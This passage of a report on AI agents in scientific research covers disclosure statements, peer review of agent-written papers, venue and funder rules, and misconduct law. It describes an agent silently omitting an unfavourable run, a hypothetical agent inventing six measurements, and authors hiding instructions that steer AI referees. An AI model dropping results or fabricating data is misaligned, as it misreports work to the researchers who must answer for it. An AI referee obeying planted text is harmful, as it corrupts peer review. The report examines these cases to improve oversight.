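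Stigma also discourages disclosure. In the same survey, 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work. Matsubara describes authors who fear that reviewers will score a polished manuscript lower once they learn that AI helped with it. The fear may be justified, since human reviewers could easily hold a disclosure against the authors, as the AI referees among the 936 agents often did.

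Jackson and colleagues say there should be no "penalty" for using AI, and Manusights reports a similar assurance from PLOS. Editors can honor such assurances in their own decisions but cannot control what reviewers and readers think. Mandatory disclosure statements would probably help more, because a disclosure attracts less attention when every paper has one.

Disclosure also takes work. The Oxford survey found that the researchers who benefit most from AI are also the most concerned about the administrative burden of disclosing it. Only 36% of all respondents record their AI use as they go, so most of the others would have to reconstruct it from memory, which is unworkable for a team of agents that ran for weeks.

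A specific disclosure can be short if the author knows what happened. Kretschmer (2026) wants mathematics journals to require detailed disclosures, and opens *On AI Disclosures* with one. In two sentences, it names the model, lists four tasks the model was used for, such as looking for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that a human wrote all the text. A disclosure for a team of agents needs more space, but the team's software can supply the model versions, dates and number of runs.

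A complete list of tools can still leave out the important choices. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, argues that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which of their choices it shaped. Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work that would let others check those choices. A team that already has approval points can produce most of this record by noting what the agents proposed and what the person decided at each point.

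### A model disclosure

Suppose that the leader of the bridge study reads the log before submission and finds the missing run. The authors could still submit a disclosure like this one, which is inadequate:

> The authors used AI tools to assist with the research and writing. They reviewed all AI-generated content and take full responsibility for the article.

A better one would be:

> Six AI agents did most of the work in this study between 5 and 19 October 2026. The planner, literature, experimenter, analyst and writer agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), and the reviewer agent ran on GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI). Dana Okafor chose the question and the photographs. The planner proposed the training method and the analysis plan, and Okafor approved both on 6 October, before the agents had access to the test photographs. The agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted every section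 of the article except the Discussion, which Okafor wrote. Okafor also revised the other sections. The article reports all five training runs the agents launched. The analyst had left out run 4, which scored 49.8%, although the plan has no rule for excluding runs. Okafor noticed this in the log on 17 October and restored the run. The log shows that its training was unstable. Luis Brandt, who took no part in the experiments, read the training code, wrote new evaluation code from the Methods section and recomputed every accuracy figure. Brandt then checked all 41 references and a random sample of 59 other claims, and found no errors. Nobody has read all 3,200 messages between the agents or tested the program on other bridges. The university's data archive holds the prompts, code, photographs and complete run log. Okafor is responsible for the question, the plan and the conclusions, and Brandt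 for the code and the numbers.

The first statement could describe either a paper in which a chatbot corrected the spelling or one in which agents did nearly everything. From the second, readers can see which decisions people made and check the dates against the log to confirm that the plan came before the results.

Both statements say that people checked the work, but only the second gives readers a way to test this. They can ask Brandt for the evaluation code and run it, and the size of the random sample gives them a rough limit on the error rate. The authors also admit that nobody read all the messages, so reviewers know that an unrecorded decision might be in them.

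Authors should keep the paragraph about run 4, though many would be tempted to cut it because it may look embarrassing and the article now reports all five runs. Readers learn from it that this analyst agent left out a bad result without permission, which is a reason to look closely at the agent's other choices. They also learn that a person examined the log closely enough to find the problem.

When authors take "full responsibility" as a group, a reader learns little about whom to contact. The second statement divides the work between two people, each of whom can explain their part. As authors, both must still make sure that someone investigates questions about any other part.

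The second statement also covers what scientists want to know when they hand work to agents. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, lists three things to establish about a delegated analysis: which methods the system used, which files it accessed and whether others can reproduce the results. The archived log and code would show the methods and files in detail, and Brandt's check partly establishes whether the results can be reproduced.

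The authors would have to adapt the statement to each journal. For Elsevier, the sentences about drafting and revising belong in the separate declaration, and the rest belongs in Methods. PLOS would accept the whole text as a dedicated section of the Methods, and a journal that follows ICMJE would also ask for a description in the cover letter. *Science*'s 2023 wording requires the full prompts, which the authors could supply as a supplement.

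None of the seven sets of rules explicitly requires authors to report the number of runs, the dates of approval or what nobody checked. Elsevier comes closest to asking for the underlying records by advising authors to keep logs, prompts, outputs and evidence of how they reviewed AI-generated text, and editors may ask to see documentation. If space is short, the authors can move the list of agents and models to a supplement, but they should keep the human decisions, the unreported run and the limits of the checking in the article itself.

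## Peer review of papers written by agents

The leader of the bridge study found the missing run by reading the log. If the paper had gone to a conference without run 4, its referees would have had almost no chance of noticing.

### What referees receive

Referees rarely receive run logs. In its *Main Track Handbook*, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) asks authors for one PDF with up to nine pages of main text, plus references, appendices and a checklist. It encourages but does not require them to add code and data, and referees don't have to read supplementary material. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also left a reproducibility statement optional in 2026.

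Referees of human work have been able to rely partly on the text of a paper because careful writing was some evidence of careful work. Writing a sound methods section took understanding, and the authors had usually watched the experiments run. Agents can produce the same text even if no one understood the methods or watched the experiments. Referees also see only the results that the team chose to report.

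### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, the online conference that accepted Trehan and Chopra's paper in October 2025, used agents as both authors and reviewers. The AI system named as first author had to contribute substantially to the planning, experiments and writing, and people could be co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who didn't see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

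| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average gap from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three AI reviewers had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned to match human scores at ICLR, but Gemini's scores still differed from the human ones by more than 2.5 points, where the largest possible gap is 5. Because the organisers averaged the three scores, one generous reviewer could raise a weak paper above the threshold. For example, a paper with 3 from GPT-5, 3 from Claude and 6 from Gemini would have passed. No human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so the organisers can't show how many good ones the AI reviewers rejected.

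Authors also declared how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing.

| Declared AI share | Complete submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| At least half at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues take the drop in the first row as a sign that better papers involved more people. This is weak evidence, because the drop amounts to about four papers and the second row hardly changes. The shares are also the authors' own estimates, which can overstate the AI's part, as Trehan and Chopra's did. The pattern across stages is more useful. People were more involved in the hypotheses and the design than in the analysis and the writing, where an agent can drop a run or overstate a result.

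The AI reviewers were good at spotting contradictions within a paper. One paper named different genes as its main finding in different places, and another gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A separate program searched the web for every reference, and 142 of the 253 papers had at least one that it could not match. Some of the unmatched references may be real but obscure, though authors themselves complained of invented ones.

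Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but its human referee suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results. A complete run log could have settled the question, but the referee did not have one.

Finding other errors required knowledge from outside the paper. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025) describes a study of towing fees in San Francisco in which the AI kept giving the wrong date for a rule change. Min Min Fong, one of the human authors, found the mistake by checking the original source. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who refereed for the conference, found the papers she saw technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", and warned that technical skill can hide poor scientific judgment.

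### The AI Scientist's workshop papers

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) reports the best-known test of agent-written papers with human referees. The team submitted three of The AI Scientist's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. The referees knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. According to Sakana AI, the company that led the work, the successful paper scored higher than 55% of the human-written ones.

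The conference's leaders, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board had agreed to the test. Lu and colleagues had decided in advance to withdraw any accepted paper, because the field had no standards yet for publishing such work.

The result shows that referees could find a fully machine-written paper good enough for a workshop, but it is weak evidence of how often they would. The workshop accepted 70% of its papers, so three submissions of average quality would have had a 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, chance of at least one acceptance. They would also have had about a 22% chance of no more than one acceptance, so the test doesn't show that the system was worse than human authors either.

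People also chose the three papers from a larger output, filtering at each stage, so the system's success rate is unknown. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, but among others and at a higher total cost. One of the criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. The team had therefore already checked what referees were least able to check, and a conference can't count on other authors to do the same.

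Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. Newer models would surely write better papers, but referees would still be judging them from a PDF.

The *Nature* paper also introduces an Automated Reviewer, which combines five AI reviews into one decision. Lu and colleagues describe it as on par with human referees because both have a balanced accuracy of about 66%. Balanced accuracy here is the average of how often a reviewer accepts papers that a conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. Two reviewers can therefore have the same score even if one accepts too many papers and the other rejects too many.

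| Mistake | Human referees | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Rejects a paper that the conference accepted | 52% | 17% |

The human figures come from an earlier NeurIPS experiment, so the comparison is rough. In the 2025 sample, the conference had rejected 56 of every 100 papers. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 66, including 29 of the rejected ones. As a first filter, it would save human referees from reading about half of the rejected papers, but it would also screen out about one in six of the accepted ones.

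### What conferences and arXiv require

Conferences can reject a paper without full review, which they call desk rejection. It is their main penalty for breaking rules on AI.

| Venue | Rule for authors | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Agents can't be authors; authors must describe agents that are an important, original or non-standard part of the method | Invented references breach the code of conduct; any attempt to manipulate reviewing is forbidden |
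| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | AI may help with the research, but people must write the text | An AI-text detector; desk rejection |
| ICLR 2027 | A mandatory section on AI use | Possible desk rejection for a substantial falsehood, plagiarism or misrepresentation by an AI model |
| arXiv | Authors must report significant use of generative AI and can't list it as an author | A one-year suspension for clear evidence of unchecked AI output |

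The NeurIPS main-track rule mentions agents, but its wording is better suited to papers that study agents than to papers they produce. In the bridge study, agents did nearly everything, but the method was ordinary training on photographs, so an author could argue that the agents were not a non-standard part of the method and leave them out.

ICLR's rule fits agent teams better, although it refers only to language models and AI tools. *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists the tasks for which authors must disclose AI use, including proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods, cleaning data and interpreting results. The tree study would have to report that agents had cleaned the data, but not that they had dropped sixty sensors. ICLR only recommends disclosing the use of AI to write code or draft the paper.

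Enforcement mostly depends on what a program can find in the text. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) explains that the conference looked for references to publications that don't exist and for reviews that a language model had probably written. These checks are easy to run and worth having, but an agent team with a good reference checker would pass them no matter how many runs its paper left out.

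The position-paper track at NeurIPS went furthest. Its chairs explain in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, a post from NeurIPS (2026), that AI-written text shifts the work of verification to referees, who can't tell whether the authors checked every line. The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into passages and estimates whether AI wrote each one. They desk-rejected 178 of 969 submissions. Pangram had flagged at least 90% of the passages in 77 of these. The other 101 had lower scores but other evidence against them, such as a declaration that the authors had not used AI. The chairs gave another 123 papers a chance to appeal.

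The chairs had tested the detector on 159 conference papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and none reached even a 50% score. This is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2%, though the chairs cite audits that put it below 0.1%. A greater limitation is that the detector identifies only who wrote the sentences. The track allows AI in the research, so a person who rewrote an agent team's report by hand would comply, however poor the experiments were.

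Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, announced the server's one-year suspension rule in May 2026, 404 Media reported. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, explained the rule to CERN Courier (2026) in *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI*. A suspension requires "incontrovertible" evidence, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the year ends, some authors remain restricted until they submit work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically three times. All co-authors who consented to the paper are normally liable.

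Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson acknowledges that screening tools quickly become outdated and that held-back papers put a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. The high threshold protects innocent authors, but it also means that the rule penalizes carelessness and does not affect a neat paper with a false result.

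### AI models as referees

Referees are under the same pressure as moderators, and many now use AI. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram classed 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated.

Confidentiality is the first difficulty. A referee who pastes an unpublished paper into a chatbot may be giving it to a company that stores it or trains models on it. Conferences handle this in different ways:

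- **NeurIPS** forbids referees to share submissions with any language model it has not sanctioned. For 2026 it also set up a NeurIPS experiment with its own interface, for authors and referees who consent. The design assigns each review at random to no AI help, open-ended help or structured help, and senior reviewers judge the reviews without knowing which is which.
- **ICML** gave referees one of two policies in 2026. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* sets them out: one bans language models, and the other allows them for understanding a paper and polishing a review, but not for listing strengths and weaknesses. The permitted tools must limit data retention and not train on what users enter.
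- **ICLR** allows limited help for 2027. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, a referee who uses a model has to file an original assessment, written without AI, along with the exchange with the model. Misuse can lead to desk rejection of all the referee's own papers.
- **NeurIPS's position-paper track** requires referees to commit to not using AI to write reviews.

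*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML enforced its ban. The organisers put an instruction in each PDF, which only a model would notice, to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. They found 795 offending reviews by 506 referees, all of whom had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked every case. They then rejected 497 papers whose designated referee had broken the rule. The offending reviews were only about 1% of the total, but the method catches little beyond copying and pasting, so this figure doesn't contradict Pangram's much higher one for ICLR.

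An approved tool would solve the confidentiality problem, but editors would still have to decide which model to trust. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), which Torres summarises, four models reviewed 200 papers already published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The most lenient model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers, and the strictest did so for all of them. The outcome of a review could therefore depend more on the editor's choice of model than on the paper.

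Torres also describes an experiment by Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim in which four models reviewed 200 published papers. Adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that the authors had already revised the manuscript once, raised the acceptance rate from 4% to 18%. Nearly all of the change came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose rate rose from 15.5% to 68.5%. If each model reviewed every paper, the other three accepted almost nothing with or without the added sentence. Le Guellec and Kim argue that a referee must be accountable for the experiments it requests, which a language model can't be.

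Authors have also hidden text in papers that instructs AI referees to judge them favourably, and the organisers of Agents4Science caught two such attempts.

AI referees are more useful for some judgments than for others. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) had GPT-4o assess papers from two finance and economics meetings in 2024, then checked which ones leading finance journals published within two years. The model's judgments of correctness and exposition helped predict publication, but its judgments of originality and significance did not. GPT-4o is an old model, though the much newer models in TASTE also struggled to judge which research was worth doing.

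*LLM-REVal* (2025) found signs that AI reviewers give lower scores to papers that mainly expose failures, risks or limitations, even when experts rated them as highly as papers on new methods. This bias could particularly harm honest agent papers. If agent teams learn what these reviewers prefer, they have another reason to leave out unfavorable results.

An AI referee on agent-run work is therefore best used to search the code and logs for specific faults, inside a system that the venue controls. A person should make the recommendation to accept or reject the paper.

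### Venues where agents are the authors

Some venues do not require human authors or referees. MoltJournal, a preprint server created by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, has no editor-in-chief, and software enforces its five rules. According to Torres, agents earn the right to publish only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. Anyone can download a log of every submission, review and decision. MoltSci, another server for agents, publishes a paper once five other agents have passed it, according to a copy of its documentation in the OpenClaw Directory.

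Five passes by agents give less assurance than five independent reviews because agents share blind spots. If their errors were as correlated as those of the judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, five reviewers would be equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.391), or about two independent ones. Outsiders can use MoltJournal's log to study its referees, for example by counting how often they passed a paper that later proved wrong, though the log doesn't make the referees any better.

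MoltJournal also discloses more about failed papers than most conferences do. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but makes rejected papers public only if their authors agree. A reader of MoltJournal's log could see that a paper had failed twice before it passed. However, the log records the reviewing and not the research, so a bridge paper that left out run 4 would still have a complete entry.

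Requiring agents to review papers in return for having their own reviewed makes them share the reviewing work they create. But it also rewards reviews that are just good enough to count, and the editor who judges them could become the new bottleneck. In the 936-agent study's agent-run journal, reviews that took little effort to produce were of little use when referees read only the text.

Agents4Science is a better model for now because human experts read the papers that reached the final stage, and all submissions, reviews and scores are public in its *Paper Submissions*. At all of these venues, a person still has to answer for mistakes.

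### Who pays for relieving referees

Submission limits are the easiest remedy to enforce. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, only one of which may lack an author qualified to referee. It will reject any excess papers at random. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, its chairs point to a rapid rise in papers with no qualified author. ICLR also reveals all authors' names after review, so a weak paper does some harm to its authors' reputations. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified referee for each paper, and anyone with four or more papers must help with the reviewing.

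Submission limits burden newcomers most, since they may have two good papers and no established co-author. A limit of 20 barely affects established researchers who use agents. arXiv's limit of two new papers a month is much tighter. One person would need almost two years to submit Gusev and Bernal Neira's 45 papers. Limits give authors some reason to check their papers before choosing which to submit, though they don't show which papers are sound.

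Separate tracks for agent-run work burden organisers, who must find suitable referees, and authors, whose papers may carry less prestige. But they let a venue ask for evidence that would be excessive for ordinary papers. At Agents4Science, the AI reviewers also left human experts with fewer than a third of the complete submissions to review, to the disadvantage of researchers whose good papers were among the rest. The main danger is that authors will hide their use of agents to get into the ordinary track. A separate track works only if its papers earn authors meaningful credit and the ordinary track asks for evidence too.

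Requiring an evidence package shifts the work of showing how AI was used to the people who ran the agents. The NeurIPS position-paper chairs support this shift because they think the research community shouldn't bear the burden of telling responsible from irresponsible use of AI. Authors who appealed had to provide a version history with the text before and after the AI edits, and show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had verified the result. They had about two weeks, which is enough time only for someone who had kept the versions. The chairs expect such audit trails to become the default.

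For an agent-run study, the package should document the research rather than the prose. It should contain the dated plan, the code, the number of runs launched and reported, and links from the main numbers to the result files. None of the conference rules in the table requires this. Teams whose software keeps a log could produce the package with little extra work, but others would have to change how they work, and small groups may need free tools. The package could also make referees' work harder if it arrived as another large file, so a program should check it before a person sees the paper.

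A code audit before review would make that check and catch faults that reading cannot reveal. The conference pays for computing and staff, and authors spend time on preparation. STAI-X used an agent to audit the code of 36 papers, and people reviewed every problem it reported. ICML's 497 rejections were about 2% of its submissions, which implies roughly 25,000 papers, so the same procedure would be far too expensive there.

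Authors could run some of the audits themselves. Torres reports that the World Bank team has released a free agent that runs more than 60 checks on research code without changing it and ranks its findings by severity. Since authors could ignore or conceal a bad result, the conference would still have to repeat some of the audits. It could check every package for completeness, audit a random sample before review, and audit all the agent-run papers that referees want to accept. Referees would waste some time on papers that later fail an audit, but the conference would not have to rerun thousands of experiments for papers it would reject anyway.

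## What funders and research-integrity offices require

Unlike a conference, which can reject a paper over a false result, funders and research-integrity offices can suspend the grant or make a university investigate. Their rules cover grant applications, the conduct of funded research, and what happens if a result proves false. The application rules are the strictest about AI, but they hardly affect agent teams, which do most of their work after the money arrives. Few rules govern the research itself. The misconduct rules are the most likely to apply to an agent-run study, since they hold whatever tools a researcher used.

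### Writing the application

In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began limiting each lead researcher to six applications a year, with exceptions for training and conference grants, after AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40 in a single round (NIH, 2025). NIH also does not consider an application to be the applicants' original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. If NIH discovers this after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, the federal body that oversees misconduct cases in health research. It can meanwhile disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

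The notice sets no threshold for "substantially". A team whose agents formulated the research question, as Fujimura's did, would take a risk by presenting that question to NIH as its own. But the notice does not prohibit an application written entirely by people for a project in which agents will do all the research.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most other sciences, is less strict. According to Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*, it only encourages applicants to describe how they used generative AI in the proposal.

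### Doing the research

In May 2026, staff from NIH and the Office of Research Integrity published reminders about AI in funded work. The reminders mention agents once, in a warning about generating whole applications or papers that may contain incorrect, misleading or copied information. They also warn that generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way could be fabrication or falsification, and this applies equally to data generated by agents.

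In the reminders, NIH also asks researchers to describe their use of AI in applications, manuscripts and presentations, including the methods someone would need to reproduce the work. NIH says it does not plan to raise concerns about AI use that follows responsible research practices. It does not explain what those practices are for a team of agents, such as who should read the run log or how much of it a laboratory should keep.

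A 2025 executive order on "Gold Standard Science" calls for reproducible research, but it instructs federal agencies, so it affects grant holders only through each agency's rules. NIH presents its reminders as part of its plan for carrying out the order. In January 2026, NSF revised the three parts of its grant guide that cover public access to publications, the sharing of results, and data management plans, according to Chapman University's *Proposal Preparation Updates From Federal Sponsors*. Authors must now deposit a paper when it is published instead of up to 12 months later, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update*. Open papers and data make results easier to reproduce, but these changes do not require anyone to attempt a reproduction.

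Since autumn 2026, following an executive order, US federal documents have called AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", so anyone looking up US rules now has to search under both the old and new names. NIH's October notice, *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), keeps the definition of AI already in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. The new name therefore doesn't limit a rule to unusually powerful systems, and the definition is broad enough to cover agent teams.

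### How misconduct rules apply to AI

NSF changed its definition of research misconduct for awards made from 8 December 2025. According to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*, the definition now also covers misconduct that a person commits with the help of someone or something else, such as AI tools, so a researcher does not fall outside the definition by arguing that an agent did it.

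The new wording on AI may not last. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access* reports that a proposed new grant guide defines misconduct without mentioning AI. The public could comment on the proposal until 24 August 2026. NSF's formal regulation, quoted in NSF OIG's *Research Misconduct*, does not mention AI either. Dropping the new wording would probably change little, because the older definition already covers people who report invented results.

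On 14 August 2026, the Office of Research Integrity released guidance on generative AI for universities that handle misconduct cases. It applies a 2024 regulation that covers research funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes NIH. The guidance creates no separate offence for AI. Extending it to agent teams is a small step, because a misconduct finding under the regulation depends on what a person did and knew, not on the tool they used.

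University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* summarises the main points for researchers:

- **Disclosure** can help a researcher answer an allegation, but a use of AI that departs from accepted practice may still be evidence of misconduct after the researcher has disclosed it.
- **Undisclosed data work**, in which AI generates or processes research data and the authors do not report it or describe it inaccurately, may be evidence of fabrication or falsification.
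- **Invented references** may fall outside the definition of fabrication, which concerns data and results. They can fall within it if the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review.

The point about references is narrower than the one in NIH's reminders three months earlier, which listed invented references as possible data fabrication without that condition. The narrower version fits the regulation better. Journals and funders can still penalise a false reference under their own rules.

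The guidance also warns universities against relying on AI detectors alone to prove misconduct. In an agent-run study, the authors may already have disclosed the AI-written text, so a detector would add little.

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) does not require universities to have a policy on AI. Its guidance also does not specify which AI-generated materials researchers should keep, according to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consulting firm Ankura.

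### A case: an agent invents six measurements

In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory with an NIH grant tests whether a drug lowers blood sugar in 40 mice. Staff treat the mice and take the readings, and a team of agents analyses the data and writes the paper. The meter fails to save six readings. The analysis code stops at the gaps, so an agent makes up six plausible values and notes this in the run log. The paper reports readings from all 40 mice. The lead scientist approves it without opening the log, and a journal publishes it. A year later, a former student tells the university that the meter's file contains only 34 readings.

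The university must open an inquiry because the allegation describes possible misconduct, concerns research covered by the federal rule, and is specific and credible enough to lead to evidence. The US health department's regulation, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), normally limits an inquiry to 90 days and a full investigation to 180 days.

The definition that Northern Kentucky University reproduces describes fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. The six values meet this definition. Researchers often fill gaps with estimates, which is legitimate if they say so, but this paper presents the values as measurements. Leaving data out can also be misconduct, because falsification includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. An investigator could ask similar questions about the missing fourth run in the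 bridge study.

The agent cannot be named as the culprit, because the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025) says that a report recommending a misconduct finding must identify the individual or individuals who committed the misconduct. The lead scientist did not make up the values but did report them, and the regulation covers reporting research as well as performing it. If a postdoctoral researcher set up the agents, the university can add that person to the case at any stage, according to the office's *Guidance on Respondents* (2026).

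The investigators must also find a significant departure from accepted practice. Presenting made-up values as measurements is such a departure in any field. Leaving a log unread is less clearly one, since few fields have agreed on what people should read when agents do the work. The policies of the funder and the university can help settle this. Ohio State, for example, makes lead scientists responsible for verifying all AI-generated data and results.

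The hardest question is what the lead scientist knew. A finding of research misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) defines acting intentionally as aiming to carry out the act, and acting knowingly as being aware of it. It defines acting recklessly as proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The table applies these definitions to five versions of the case. Its entries are interpretations of the rule, not decisions by the office.

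| What the lead scientist knew or did before publication | Likely state of mind |
|---|---|
| Had no reason to suspect invented data | None of the three |
| Had read general warnings that agents invent data, and checked nothing | Open to argument |
| Knew that the same agents had invented readings in an earlier study, and checked nothing | Reckless |
| Read the log entry about the six values and published anyway | Knowing |
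| Told the agent to fill the gaps and present the values as measurements | Intentional and knowing |

The second version will probably be common. A university could argue that the scientist knew of the risk, since reports of agents inventing results are easy to find and NIH's reminders warn about AI-generated data. The scientist could reply that a general warning is not enough. The office's guidance partly supports that reply, because it requires that the person knew of a risk "under the particular circumstances", not just that they should have taken more care. If general knowledge were enough, almost anyone who used agents and missed an invented number could face a finding.

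A scientist who compared a random sample of values with the meter's file was not indifferent to the risk, even if the sample missed all six. With 40 readings and a sample of ten, that would happen about 15% of the time. A scientist who had read the warnings and checked nothing has a much weaker defence.

The same conduct could be judged differently under an NSF grant. *Assessing Intent in RM Investigations* (2021), a guide from NSF's inspector general, counts a "lack of proper caution" as reckless, and someone can lack caution without knowing of any particular risk. When the health department revised its own rule, several commenters asked for examples distinguishing careless from reckless supervision. The department responded by tying its definition of recklessness to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and the 2026 guidance gives no examples of supervision either. Universities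 that run agent teams need such examples because supervision may be most of their scientists' work.

The known-risk test can also reward people for not looking. A scientist who never opens a log leaves no evidence that they knew about the invented values, while one who opens it and misses the entry may have to explain why. Spector-Bagdady argues in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* for setting standards in advance because intent is hard to establish afterwards. For instance, a university could require lead scientists to confirm before submission that someone has compared the data with the original measurements. A scientist who signed without checking could hardly claim they were unaware of the risk.

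### If the log is missing

The university has to prove misconduct on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, and the scientist has to prove any defence, such as honest error, to the same standard. In this case the log would help the university by proving that six values were invented, and the scientist by showing that an agent invented them without being told to. If the system records who opens the log, those records can also show that the scientist never saw the entry.

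The regulation treats it as evidence of misconduct if the scientist deletes the log after learning of the allegation, or claims to have the log but refuses to hand it over. Neither provision covers a log that the AI provider erased automatically before anyone complained, or one that never existed because nobody had switched on logging. HHS notes that a university may still draw conclusions against the scientist from other facts in such cases. A scientist without a log would find it much harder to show that the agent had acted alone.

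Whenever possible, the university must secure the evidence before or when it notifies the scientist. Ankura warns that AI-related evidence may be spread over personal devices, outside platforms and temporary chat histories. A university that doesn't know which services its agent teams use may not secure that evidence in time. If the scientist stops cooperating, the university can still decide the case on the evidence it has.

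If the investigators conclude that the scientist was careless but not reckless, there is no misconduct under the federal rule, but the paper still contains six invented values and needs a correction or retraction. The university may tell the journal that the data are unreliable even while the case is open. It can also act under its own policies, though Ankura notes that breaking a university's AI policy is not in itself research misconduct.

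### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in their fourth version, are non-binding. Laws and the rules of universities and funders take precedence over them. The Commission presents its recommendations as a translation of existing expectations, not as new requirements or a separate standard for research with AI. A university or funder that wants to enforce them has to write them into its own rules and should specify the version, since the Commission published the third in May 2026 and the fourth in October.

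The fourth version describes agents as systems that act with a degree of autonomy and use tools to achieve goals. It also says that AI could become a fundamental partner or tool in research, and cites mathematical problems recently solved with its help. Researchers, not the agents, remain accountable for the integrity of what they produce with AI. Their institutions share that accountability, whereas a US misconduct finding names individuals.

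The Commission also advises researchers to consider whether AI is the right tool for a task, protect confidential material and disclose their use of AI. The guidelines have separate chapters for institutions and funders. In the first version (2024), the Commission advised institutions to monitor how their staff use AI and, where possible, to run tools they control themselves. It advised funders to ask applicants about their use of AI and make it easy for them to report it. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) describes the May revision as limited and technical, though it included new recommendations.

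British guidance is also mostly advice. The UK Research Integrity Office's *Embracing AI with integrity* (2025) advises researchers to check their funder's conditions and, before using an AI tool, to ask whether they can adequately document and disclose its use. For an agent team, this means having a working log before the first experiment. The guide does not cover deliberate breaches. It describes AI as either an assistant or a research tool, but a team of agents can be both in the same study.

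One of its examples would suit agent teams well. At the University of East Anglia, ethical approval lasts one year instead of the usual five for projects that use AI, because the technology changes so fast. Under that rule, a laboratory that replaced its agents' models halfway through a long study would have to explain the change to an ethics committee within a year.

In *The Concordat to Support Research Integrity and Generative AI* (2025), the UK Committee on Research Integrity (UK CORI) said it planned more detailed guidance for researchers, employers and funders by April 2026. That month, UK CORI warned in its *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) that verification and oversight may become hidden labour. The main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), issued a policy on generative AI in 2024 that covers writing and assessing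 funding applications, but not the funded research. The policy may have changed since.

### What researchers have to keep

Duties to keep records differ in whom they bind and when they begin.

| Source | Who should keep records | What they should keep |
|---|---|---|
| US health department's misconduct regulation | Institutions with Public Health Service funding | All evidence secured in a misconduct case, for seven years after the case ends |
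| Office of Research Integrity's guidance (non-binding) | The same institutions | Ideally, records that let a reviewer trace a result back to its source data |
| University of Arizona | Its researchers | All chat logs |
| University of Illinois | Its researchers | Unedited AI outputs, to provide on request |
| National Archives | US federal agencies | AI materials that qualify as federal records |

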